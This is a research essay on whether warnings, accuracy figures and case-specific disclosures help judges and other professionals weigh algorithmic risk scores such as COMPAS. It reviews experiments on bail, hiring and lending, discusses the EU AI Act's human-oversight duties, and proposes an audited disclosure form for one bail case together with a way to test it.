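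The Supreme Court had more specific information that it left out of the five cautions. Its opinion cites a California study in which the score for general reoffending met the conventional accuracy standard of 0.70, but the score for violence did not. It also cites guidance from Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, which expects staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool misses. The department explains that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, will get a medium or high violence score even without any violent offence. A judge could check whether that description fits the defendant. A match wouldn't prove the score wrong, but it would stop the judge from assuming that a high violence score means a violent past.

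### Testing the warnings on 50 bail cases

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The 878 participants, American lay people with jury experience, decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants also estimated the likelihood of reoffending and reported their confidence.

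The warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants didn't get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

The researchers then varied the experiment in ways that address several possible explanations for this result:

| Possible explanation | Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The official wording was hard to understand | Plain wording | Essentially the same |
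| Participants didn't know how inaccurate the predictions were | Added information about their low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| Participants stuck to a decision they had already made | No first decision before seeing the prediction | Still no effect of the court's warnings on bail decisions |
| The cases seemed too minor | More defendants who committed violent crimes, with predictions of either general or violent crime | No change |
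| Participants had too little motivation or experience | Feedback on outcomes and payment for accuracy | Small, weakly significant effect |
| The warnings were easy to overlook | Strong graphical warnings, with feedback and payment | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

Only the last combination had a clearly significant effect on decisions, and it made them worse. Participants became more willing to reject the program's advice, and they rejected more of the advice they should have accepted.

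The warnings could change estimates without changing decisions because a decision changes only when the estimate crosses a cut-off. Suppose a participant denies bail whenever the estimated risk is above 50%. If a warning lowers the estimate from 70% to 62%, the participant still denies bail. A warning therefore has to shift estimates a lot, or affect many borderline cases, before the number of people on bail changes.

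Participants may also have relied too little on the program for a warning to make much difference. In the earlier bail experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed only 7.6% of their predictions after seeing the program's answer. If people in the later study were similar, a warning that prevented a quarter of those changes would alter fewer than 2 decisions in 100. The 878 participants were also spread over many versions of the experiment, which makes small effects harder to detect. The study is good evidence that the warnings don't have a large effect on bail decisions, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

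Lower confidence might matter more in a courtroom, because an unsure judge can ask the defence lawyer another question or order a report, whereas a participant can only choose one of the same two answers. On the other hand, bail was a favourable setting for testing most of the cautions. Bail decisions depend heavily on forecasts, so doubts about a forecast should affect them more than they affect sentencing, where judges also consider blame and deterrence.

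### Why a general warning cannot pick out the mistakes

None of the five cautions tells a judge which scores are wrong. A judge who takes them seriously can only trust every score less, or every score for a broad group. Simple arithmetic shows when that helps. Consider the yes-or-no cases in which a person at first disagrees with the AI. Let q be the share of these in which the AI is right, and a the share in which the person accepts its answer. If the person accepts good and bad advice equally often, then:

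share of correct final decisions = (1 − q) + a × (2q − 1)

As in the invented example at the start, a warning that lowers *a* reduces accuracy when the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, and raises it when the AI is right in less than half. But when the AI is right in less than half, the person would do best to ignore it altogether, so a court that believed its tool was this inaccurate should withhold the score instead of showing it with a warning.

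The published figures from the first bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues imply that the program was right in about 64% of the cases where it and the participants disagreed. At that rate, a warning that lowered acceptance by 10 percentage points would lead to about 3 fewer correct decisions in every 100 disagreements. Because disagreements made up only 28% of cases, that is less than 1 fewer correct decision in every 100 cases overall. An effect of this size, in either direction, is far too small for most experiments to detect.

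The formula leaves out people's ability to recognise some of the AI's mistakes. That ability can make a general warning more harmful. For example, a person might accept 60% of the AI's good advice and 40% of its bad advice. If a warning halves both rates, to 30% and 20%, acceptance falls by 30 percentage points for good advice but only 20 for bad advice, because the person accepted more of the good advice to begin with.

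This could explain why the graphical warnings made participants reject advice more when it was closer to the truth, though Engel and Grgić-Hlača's result doesn't establish the cause. Participants who received feedback may also have overreacted to the mistakes they saw.

A court that considers needless detention much worse than a crime committed by someone on release may accept less accuracy in return for fewer detentions. It would want judges to doubt predictions of a new crime but not predictions of good behaviour. Except where they concern minority offenders, the Wisconsin cautions don't distinguish between the two.

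### Reading an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure seems more useful than a vague caution, but people need something to compare it with. COMPAS was right for about 65% of defendants in the Broward data, while unaided participants in similar experiments were right 60% to 62% of the time. The tool was slightly more accurate than those participants, which would be a reason for them to follow it more. A judge who learns only the 65% figure may think it poor and trust the score less. If participants in the warning experiment didn't know their own accuracy, learning that the program's accuracy was low gave them no clear reason to rely on it more or less.

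A high accuracy figure can also mislead. A judge who reads that COMPAS correctly predicts in 89% of cases whether a defendant will be re-arrested for a violent crime may be impressed, unless the court adds that always predicting "no" is equally accurate.

A judge deciding one defendant's case learns more from the outcomes for each risk label than from overall accuracy. In the Broward data, 61% of people with medium or high scores had a new arrest within two years, compared with 31% of people with low scores. These figures would correct a judge who assumed that nearly everyone with a high score reoffends, or that hardly anyone with a low score does. They also give the judge a starting estimate to raise or lower based on private information. However, they don't identify which people with medium or high scores were among the 39% who had no new arrest.

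A skin cancer experiment illustrates how hard it is to measure the effect of stated accuracy. In *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process*, Zanwar (2023) asked 61 people, most of them medical students or professionals, to estimate the probability of melanoma in 15 cases. Half were told the algorithm's error rate and how its developers had trained it, and the rest were told nothing about it. Separately, half saw 15 correct predictions, and the rest saw 15 predictions of which 3 were noticeably wrong.

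The error rate and training details had no significant effect on participants' confidence in the algorithm, on how much they said it had influenced them, or on how far their estimates were from its predictions. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't separate the effect of the error rate from that of the training details.

Participants' estimates differed from the less reliable algorithm's predictions by an average of 20 percentage points, and from the reliable one's by 14. Zanwar concludes that people didn't blindly follow the less reliable algorithm's mistakes, but this doesn't mean that they trusted it less in general. If the extra distance came only from its 3 wrong predictions, it would be about 29 points for each. People who ignored the algorithm completely could have produced such a gap, because a sensible estimate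 is far from an obviously wrong prediction.

### Accuracy that professionals assume

Legal professionals may rely on an algorithm even without an accuracy figure. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in these fields. About 42% had worked as lawyers or were law students, 31% had been paralegals, 29% had worked in law enforcement, and 3% had been judges. (Some had held more than one of these roles.)

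In the first of three experiments, participants read about eight defendants from the Broward data and estimated the probability that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed the second estimate at random to a survey of 286 people like the participant, a judge with more than 10 years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past defendants. The number was the same whatever the source, and the researchers tried to avoid wording that might indicate how accurate the source had been.

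Most participants (79%) trusted their own estimates more than the advice, giving the advice less than half of the weight. The judge's advice received about 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's received 6% more than the judge's. On a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the algorithm and the judge did not differ significantly.

The main reason participants gave for trusting the algorithm was that algorithms are accurate, though nobody had told them so. One mentioned the statistical analysis behind the estimate, and another assumed that the algorithm was reasonably objective. The experiment did not vary stated accuracy, so it doesn't show how a figure would have affected participants' trust. It does suggest that leaving out a tool's accuracy won't stop judges from forming their own view of how accurate it is. An accuracy figure of 65% might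 correct some of these assumptions.

Some participants' stated views of algorithms did not match their behaviour. One wrote that algorithms aren't very reliable for human behaviour, yet changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but ignored the advice. These are selected examples, and other participants may have been more consistent. They fit the warning experiment, in which participants' confidence changed but their decisions did not. Asking judges whether a warning has made them more sceptical is therefore a poor test of whether the warning works.

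A second experiment asked participants to imagine being a judge deciding whether to issue a search warrant. A source had recognised a suspect with 75% confidence. The source was an anonymous informant who had seen footage of the crime on television, an eyewitness looking through police photographs, or a facial recognition program. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher for the eyewitness and the program than for the informant. Since the stated confidence was always the same, participants also considered its source, which is reasonable because 75% from an unreliable source may be worth less. Some participants who worried that facial recognition was racially biased still said they would probably issue the warrant.

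In the third experiment, participants sentenced a man who had admitted conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, and an adviser recommended 2. Participants chose sentences closer to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from a judge or an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may accept an algorithm's forecasts more readily than its judgements about punishment. They also suggest that a request for leniency is more persuasive from a prosecutor, who would normally want a longer sentence. A warning that suits risk scores may therefore be unnecessary for proposed sentences, or may need to address different doubts.

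### A statement about one answer

People who use language models often see a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes. Like the Wisconsin cautions, it applies equally to every answer. The alternative is a statement that varies by answer, such as "I'm not sure about this date".

A general notice and warnings on specific answers can have very different effects even when they reduce reliance by about the same amount. For example, a person might initially disagree with an AI in 100 cases, 60 of which the AI gets right. The person accepts 80% of the AI's answers without a warning and 60% with a general notice. If the AI instead marks 30 answers as doubtful, the person accepts 20% of those and 80% of the rest. Only 10 of the marked answers are right, compared with 50 of the other 70.

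| | No warning | General notice | 30 answers marked as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is right (of 60) | 48 | 36 | 42 |
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong (of 40) | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| Accepts in total | 80 | 60 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 56 | 52 | 62 |

The benefit depends entirely on whether the marks appear more often beside wrong answers than beside right ones. If the AI marked 30 answers at random, the person would make about 52 correct decisions, the same as with the general notice. Hedging that appears equally often beside right and wrong answers is therefore no more useful than a general warning.

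The experiments on feedback show a similar contrast. In the study by Jones and colleagues, learning a language-model assistant's track record raised or lowered people's general trust in it, whereas in Li and Steyvers's study, the confidence stated beside each answer helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

However, this comparison favours the specific statement too strongly. The dot experiment didn't involve a language model, whose expressions of doubt may be a much less reliable guide to its mistakes. The experiment shows that people can use a good signal of uncertainty, but it didn't test how good the signals from real assistants are.

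A court could attach a specific statement to a risk score without using a language model. For example, it could note that few people in the tool's data had a record like the defendant's. Unlike the five cautions, this note would appear only on some reports, so it would give the judge information specific to the case.

### Instructions that describe a method

People who read a warning learn what might be wrong with a recommendation, but they usually have to work out what to do about it. An instruction can be more useful if it describes a step they can take.

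A good example is the addition rule from the demand-forecasting experiments, under which people depart from the algorithm only because of private information. A judge with a list of the tool's inputs could apply this rule by starting with the re-arrest rate for the defendant's score and adjusting that rate only for facts the score omits.

The Department of Corrections' advice to expect disagreement in about 10% of cases is more concrete than a general caution, but it doesn't identify which cases those are. An official who overruled the tool in a random 10% of cases would follow the advice and gain nothing. The useful part of the guidance is its reason for disagreeing, which is that the case has circumstances the tool doesn't pick up.

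An instruction to ignore a score is hard to follow once the decision-maker has seen it. Wisconsin judges may use the COMPAS score when setting conditions of supervision, but not when choosing the length of a prison term. They see the score before making either decision, so it can still anchor the length they choose. Having judges decide the length before seeing the score would reduce anchoring and create a record of what they had decided without it. No such record existed in Loomis's case.

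Instructions can fail even when people understand them. Virginia's judges did not reduce incarceration overall despite explicit instructions. They may have understood the goal but put more weight on avoiding blame or preventing crime, in which case clearer wording would not have helped.

### Notice, appeals and the duty to give reasons

The best defence of the Wisconsin warnings is that they have legal purposes besides improving judges' forecasts. A presentence report goes to the defendant as well as the judge. Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the court, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have challenged any wrong answer. Defence lawyers can also learn from the warnings what to argue, for example that nobody has finished testing the tool on people in Wisconsin.

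This benefit doesn't depend on how the judge reacts to the text, so the null results don't count against it. The secrecy of the method limits the benefit, because the lawyer can argue that COMPAS may be inaccurate but can't show that it gave one of the client's arrests too much weight. The defendant can correct mistakes in his record because he has the list of questions and answers, which he would have even without the warnings.

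The warnings could also help on appeal, because a higher court can see what the judge knew about the score and compare it with the reasons the judge gave. But in Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an irrelevant or improper factor. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. A judge can give that assurance honestly and be mistaken, just as some of the professionals in the study by Kennedy and colleagues doubted the algorithm and followed it anyway. Comparing many sentences given with and without scores could reveal the scores' influence, but an appeal concerns only one defendant's sentence.

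The duty to give reasons is the most promising part of the ruling because it applies to the decision itself. A judge must name factors other than COMPAS that independently support the sentence. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the court's warnings, so their results don't show whether this duty works. It is likely to have the opposite effect to Kentucky's rule, which made it easier to agree with a recommendation by asking judges for a reason when they rejected it. Because Wisconsin asks for support when judges use a score, it should be harder for them to depend on the score alone.

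However, a judge can usually meet the requirement by citing the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record. Both are relevant to almost every sentence, and they will often agree with the COMPAS score, since it also draws on the criminal record. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in *Loomis*, wanted judges to also evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would be harder to do with a stock phrase. But she admitted that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and had refused its maker's offer to submit a brief. A trial judge with less time and no expert would struggle to write a better evaluation.

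These legal purposes are good reasons to print the warnings, but they don't support the court's main argument that the cautions would help judges give each score its proper weight. The court approved the use of COMPAS on the condition that judges observe its limitations and cautions, so it matters whether judges can do so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticizes the court more broadly for relying on judges' oversight instead of examining the algorithm's quality and whether it should affect a sentence at all. The *Harvard Law Review* comment even suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies are available.

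The ruling allows for a better disclosure. The court wanted the cautions updated as evidence arrives, and suggested that a completed Wisconsin study could replace the warning that none exists. Such a study could give the re-arrest rate for each score among offenders in the state. If a judge read that 55% of Wisconsin offenders with a score of 8 were arrested again (an invented figure), the judge would know what the score meant in Wisconsin, and not only that it might be wrong.

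## Designing and testing a disclosure

A court that can give judges the re-arrest rate for each score still has to decide when in the hearing to show it and whether to show it in every case. It also needs a way to test whether the information improves the judges' decisions.

### A first estimate before the score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), compared six ways of presenting a model's risk estimate. Online, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 past cases with known outcomes, in one of these formats:

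- the case description alone;
- the description and the model's estimate;
- the same, with the model's estimate already filled in as the answer;
- a first estimate from the description, then the model's estimate and a chance to revise;
- the model's estimate and the facts that had raised or lowered it;
- the model's estimate, with the real outcome after each answer.

The table gives accuracy on a scale where a perfect forecaster would score 1:

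| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| First estimate, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's estimate, then the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model without a person | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The other two formats did not differ significantly from showing the model's estimate alone.

Asking participants for a first estimate worked best in both tasks, but the gain was small. In the task about defendants, it was about as large as the gain from making the model 1% more accurate. Most of the improvement over the description alone came before participants saw the model's estimate for the case, since their first estimates already scored 0.772. They seem to have learned from the model's estimates in earlier cases what level of risk to expect.

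Showing participants the outcomes as well as the model's estimate made their predictions less accurate than showing them the estimate alone. A defendant either violates the terms of release or doesn't, and after seeing the first outcome, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, as if a good forecast had to be certain.

Participants who made their own estimate before seeing the model's relied on the model no more when it was accurate than when it was not. But making a first estimate did reduce a racial difference in reliance. When the model's estimate was higher than people's usual estimate, participants who saw it straight away gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Asking for a first estimate reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

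Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested the order again with lay participants who assessed offenders from Pennsylvania. Some participants saw the tool's estimate with the description, and others recorded provisional answers first. Those who answered first ended up closer to the tool's estimate, the opposite of the result expected if the estimate worked as an anchor. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups, and the experiment did not reproduce the racial difference that Green and Chen had found.

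A court that asks judges for a first estimate should therefore expect little change in accuracy. The estimate is more useful as a record of what the judge thought before seeing the score, which the court will need to test the disclosure.

### Flags before or after the evidence

Timing mattered much more in an experiment on lying. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk briefly and then each secretly choose to split or steal the prize. Almost all say they will split, but 46% steal.

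In the experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. For two groups, an algorithm flagged two clips as very likely to end in stealing and two as very unlikely. Three-quarters of the flags were correct, though participants did not know this. One group saw each flag before the clip and the other saw it afterwards, just before answering. The table covers the clips that the algorithm flagged:

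| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Correct answers, "very unlikely" clips | 63% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct answers, "very likely" clips | 41% | 61% | 47% |

Both groups had the same information by the time they answered, but early flags changed people's estimates far more than late ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. People who saw the flag late were more confident in their own ability. The groups spent equally long on the clips, so those who saw the flag early had not skipped them.

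Early flags improved accuracy because the algorithm was right much more often than the participants were.

The type of evidence may explain why order mattered here but hardly mattered in the experiments on re-arrest. A viewer who expects a contestant to steal can interpret a sideways glance as guilt, whereas a list of past convictions leaves less room for interpretation. A bail hearing includes both kinds of evidence. A judge who already knows the score is high may find the defendant's excuse for missing court less convincing, though none of these experiments tested judges. It seems sensible to show a score early when the judge has little to add to it, and late when the hearing is likely to reveal facts the tool lacks.

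### An aid that recommends nothing

Some designers leave out the recommendation and help people examine the evidence themselves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared such "hypothesis-driven" aids with ordinary recommendations. In their experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants got a recommendation from a simulated AI with 70% accuracy, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Others got only the tools for exploring the evidence, and a control group got no help.

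Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers also measured how much evidence participants needed before they said "yes":

threshold = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A positive threshold means the person is reluctant to say "yes".

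Recommendations lowered people's threshold for accepting a theme by 0.19 to 0.34. Suppose that 70 of 200 puzzles contain the theme, and a person accepts it in 35 of those 70 and in 13 of the other 130, giving 152 correct answers. If the threshold falls by 0.34 and the person's ability stays the same, the person accepts the theme in about 44 of the 70 and 23 of the 130, giving about 151 correct answers. Accuracy hardly changes, but false alarms almost double. In a bail hearing, the same shift could lead judges to set cash bail needlessly more often.

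Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold for saying "yes" close to the control group's, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The case for this design is weaker than that similarity suggests, because its estimated effect on the threshold (−0.09) was not very different from that of a plain recommendation (−0.19), and the difference may be due to chance. The control group was also very reluctant to say "yes", with a threshold of about 1.16, so recommendations moved people closer to a neutral threshold of zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong "yes" is compared with a wrong "no".

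### Advising only when it should help

A court could also show the score in some cases and withhold it in others. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, began with Green and Chen's data on people's first estimates. The person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the model's in 66% of predictions and more accurate in 36%. In about a third of the cases where it was more accurate, seeing the model's estimate made the person's answer worse.

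Noti and Chen therefore trained a second model, an advising policy, to decide when to show the risk estimate. They took 6,250 unaided predictions by 250 people about defendants whose outcomes were known. They labelled each one "advise" if the risk model had been more accurate than the person and "don't advise" otherwise. The policy learned to predict this label from the defendant's description, the risk estimate and the person's own estimate.

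They then tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. Everyone made a first estimate, and five groups received different amounts of advice:

| When participants saw the model's estimate | Accuracy | Adopted the estimate exactly when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the trained policy chose to show it | 0.781 | 74% |
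| Only when it really was more accurate than theirs | 0.825 | 72% |

The last row is an upper limit, because choosing those cases required knowing what the defendant later did. The trained policy showed the estimate in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it in 74%. It brought participants' accuracy close to the risk model's, which was about 0.80.

People followed advice much more often when they received less of it. Even among participants who received advice at random, those who happened to get it less often responded to it more strongly, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before seeing it. Without advice, people gave a risk of 0% in about a tenth of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The model never gave 0%. People who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving 0% themselves,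 but people advised by the trained policy still did.

The policy also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would violate the terms of release. Compared with constant advice, the trained policy cut false alarms from 38% to 23% of the defendants who complied, but raised missed violations from 42% to 51% of those who did not. Because only about a third of the defendants committed a violation, the trained policy led to fewer mistakes in total. But if a court considers a missed violation three times as bad as a false alarm, the two approaches perform almost equally well.

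To use such a policy in court, judges would have to record a first estimate in every case. Training it would require many past estimates from judges, along with outcomes, which exist only for released defendants. The participants also had almost no private information, so a policy trained on their predictions could not learn when a judge has heard something important from the defence lawyer.

### Recommendations that allow for what people know

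In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) changed the recommendations themselves. They cite a review of 53 articles by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone in only 16. One reason may be that designers usually train an algorithm to be accurate on its own, without considering what its user already knows.

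In the experiment, 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew each applicant's role, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All engineers were good hires, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the role or the personality type alone would decide correctly 76% of the time.

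| Recommendation rule | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Best guess for all, silent on unclear types | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Best guess for non-engineers | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Best guess for non-engineers, silent on unclear types | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

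Changing the recommendation for type E raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.6%. At least half of type-E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them. Participants already knew to hire engineers, so they needed advice about everyone else. The new rule would have been no more accurate than the old one if it had been applied without a person. Accuracy rose because participants often overruled it for engineers.

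This task was much simpler than a court's. Participants had a chart showing how role and personality determined an applicant's quality, and an explanation of the algorithm's rule. Even so, 39% of those who received recommendations answered at least one question about the rule incorrectly. The benefits were clearer among those who understood the rule.

A court that used this approach would train its recommendations on the cases that judges find difficult. It would have to explain this to judges, because the recommendation would no longer be the tool's best prediction about the defendant. Noti and Chen avoid this problem by leaving the risk estimates unchanged and choosing only when to show them.

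### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for courts, hiring and lending. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Three articles bear directly on disclosure:

- Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the information needed to interpret its output.
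- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.
- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

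An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in areas such as the courts, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

None of the three articles specifies how many of a system's mistakes an overseer has to catch. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a general notice, although the Wisconsin warnings did not change bail decisions when researchers tested them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The most demanding form of oversight it describes requires appropriate reliance as well as error detection.

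Six months of logs is also too short to check many risk scores. A court that wants to compare predictions with re-arrests over two years has to keep the predictions and the judges' decisions for longer.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

One purpose of human oversight, according to *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, is to counter AI bias and protect people from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested in an experiment whether oversight does this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated.

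The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in decisions but not nationality bias.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often. Both can be true, because people who ignore most advice can ignore both kinds equally. The result therefore shows that the overseers failed to single out the discriminatory advice, but not that they deferred blindly to the AI.

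Discrimination is hard to detect in a single case. An AI may have a good reason to recommend rejecting one woman, and the bias may show only when someone compares hundreds of its recommendations for men and women. A note beside each recommendation can't replace that comparison. Gaube and colleagues assign the comparison to a separate level of oversight, where people monitor many decisions together and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

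### From an audit to a disclosure

These experiments, together with those on feature transparency, suggest a procedure for writing a disclosure:

1. Find the cases in which people and the model make different mistakes.
2. Choose a fact that separates the model's good advice from its bad advice.
3. State that fact in each case where it applies.
4. Decide when the decision-maker should see it.
5. Test it.

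McLaughlin and Spiess argue on theoretical grounds for starting with people's mistakes. If designers have only records of decisions made without AI, and people follow advice more readily when they would otherwise have made a mistake, the safest approach is to learn where people go wrong and suggest a different action in those cases.

People who oversee an AI may also want help deciding where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for errors where the AI was known to be weak or focused on borderline cases.

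Consider again the 21-year-old man with a score of 4 for failure to appear, who missed a court date last year because he was in hospital. Suppose the county recommends cash bail when the risk of a missed hearing is above 30%. An invented audit covers 500 defendants with the same score and an earlier missed date. All of them got a signature bond, and judges had recorded their own estimates before seeing the score:

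| | Judges' average estimate | Rate for the score | Actually missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 defendants | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| Confirmed reason for the earlier missed date (100) | 20% | 36% | 18% |
| No confirmed reason (400) | 25% | 36% | 41% |
| Employed (250) | 22% | 36% | 33% |
| Not employed (250) | 26% | 36% | 39% |

Judges were close to the truth about defendants with a confirmed reason, such as a hospital stay, but too optimistic about the others. The rate for the score was twice the true rate for those with a confirmed reason and much closer to the truth for the rest. A judge therefore needs to know whether someone has confirmed the reason.

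Employment also predicts who will miss a hearing, but it is not worth putting in the disclosure. The risk is above the 30% cut-off for people with or without jobs, so employment alone doesn't change the recommended action. A confirmed reason does change it, because it moves the risk across the cut-off.

Because the audit covers only 100 defendants, the 18% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which still leaves it below the cut-off. For a rarer reason, the court might have only a dozen cases and should not print a rate. The audit also leaves out defendants who did not get a signature bond. If judges gave these bonds mainly to people whose explanations they believed, the rate for everyone else may be higher than 18%.

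### The text for one bail case

The judge would hear from the lawyers and write down an estimate before opening the disclosure. This order gives the defence lawyer a chance to explain the missed date before the judge knows the score. The form could read:

In this sample disclosure for a bail decision, the judge writes down an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing before opening the rest. The judge then sees the failure-to-appear score, 4 out of 6, and learns that 36% of 500 similar defendants in the county missed a hearing. The next item to check is the defendant's missed court date, which accounts for 2 of the 4 points, although the score does not consider why he missed it. He was in the hospital, and court staff have confirmed the dates with the hospital. The judge should therefore start from 18%, the rate for defendants with the same score and a confirmed reason, rather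 than 41%, the rate for those without one. The judge should change the 18% only for facts that are not in the score, because it already reflects the missed date and the reason for it. The county guideline is a signature bond at 30% or below and cash bail above 30%.

The wording is meant to prevent double counting. It gives the judge a rate that already combines the score with the hospital stay, so the judge doesn't have to work out how much to subtract. It also identifies the facts the judge should not use again. Knowing the AI's inputs did not stop the radiologists from double counting, so a court can't assume the instruction will work.

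The missed date also raises the man's new-arrest score from 4 to 5, so a complete form would need a similar line for that score, with its own rate from past cases.

Confirming why a defendant missed a hearing takes staff time, and some defendants can prove their reason more easily than others. Someone with a regular doctor can get a letter, while someone who slept through a hearing after a night shift may have no proof. The form should therefore list an unconfirmed reason as "not confirmed" rather than "none".

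### A test with judges

The court should first test the form on past cases with known outcomes. Judges or other court professionals would take part, because online participants work under very different conditions. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, for example, half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less.

The researchers should randomly assign participants to one of three groups:

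- the score alone;
- the score and a general caution;
- the score and the new form.

Every group should write a first estimate and have the hospital record in the case file. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell whether the form itself helped or its readers had more information. Comparing the form's readers with the group given a general caution shows whether the form does more than make judges sceptical.

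Participants should give both a revised estimate and a decision, because a test that records only one could miss an effect or misjudge its size. Fogliato and colleagues found that people often predicted re-arrest even when they estimated the risk at well below 50%, and that they moved their estimates towards the tool's much more readily than they changed their yes-or-no predictions.

The main results should be how often judges accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, among cases where they at first disagreed. The form works as intended if judges accept less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. The researchers should also report these rates by the defendant's race, because a form that helps on average may still widen a gap between racial groups.

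Even a sound recommendation can look wrong in a single case, so the researchers should also add up the harm from all the decisions, weighting each kind of error by the county's own values. A cut-off of 30% implies that a missed hearing is about 2.3 times as bad as needless cash bail (a ratio of 7 to 3).

The test needs many cases because wrong advice that a judge initially disagrees with is uncommon. Each group needs about 385 decisions on such advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%. These decisions made up roughly 10% of all cases in the first bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. If each judge decides 50 cases, about 5 will count, so each group needs at least 77 judges, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same judge tend to resemble each other. Such a study would be large but feasible, given that Skeem and colleagues recruited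 340 judges.

Researchers could reduce the number by including more cases with wrong advice, but participants might then find the tool unreliable and trust it less than they would in court.

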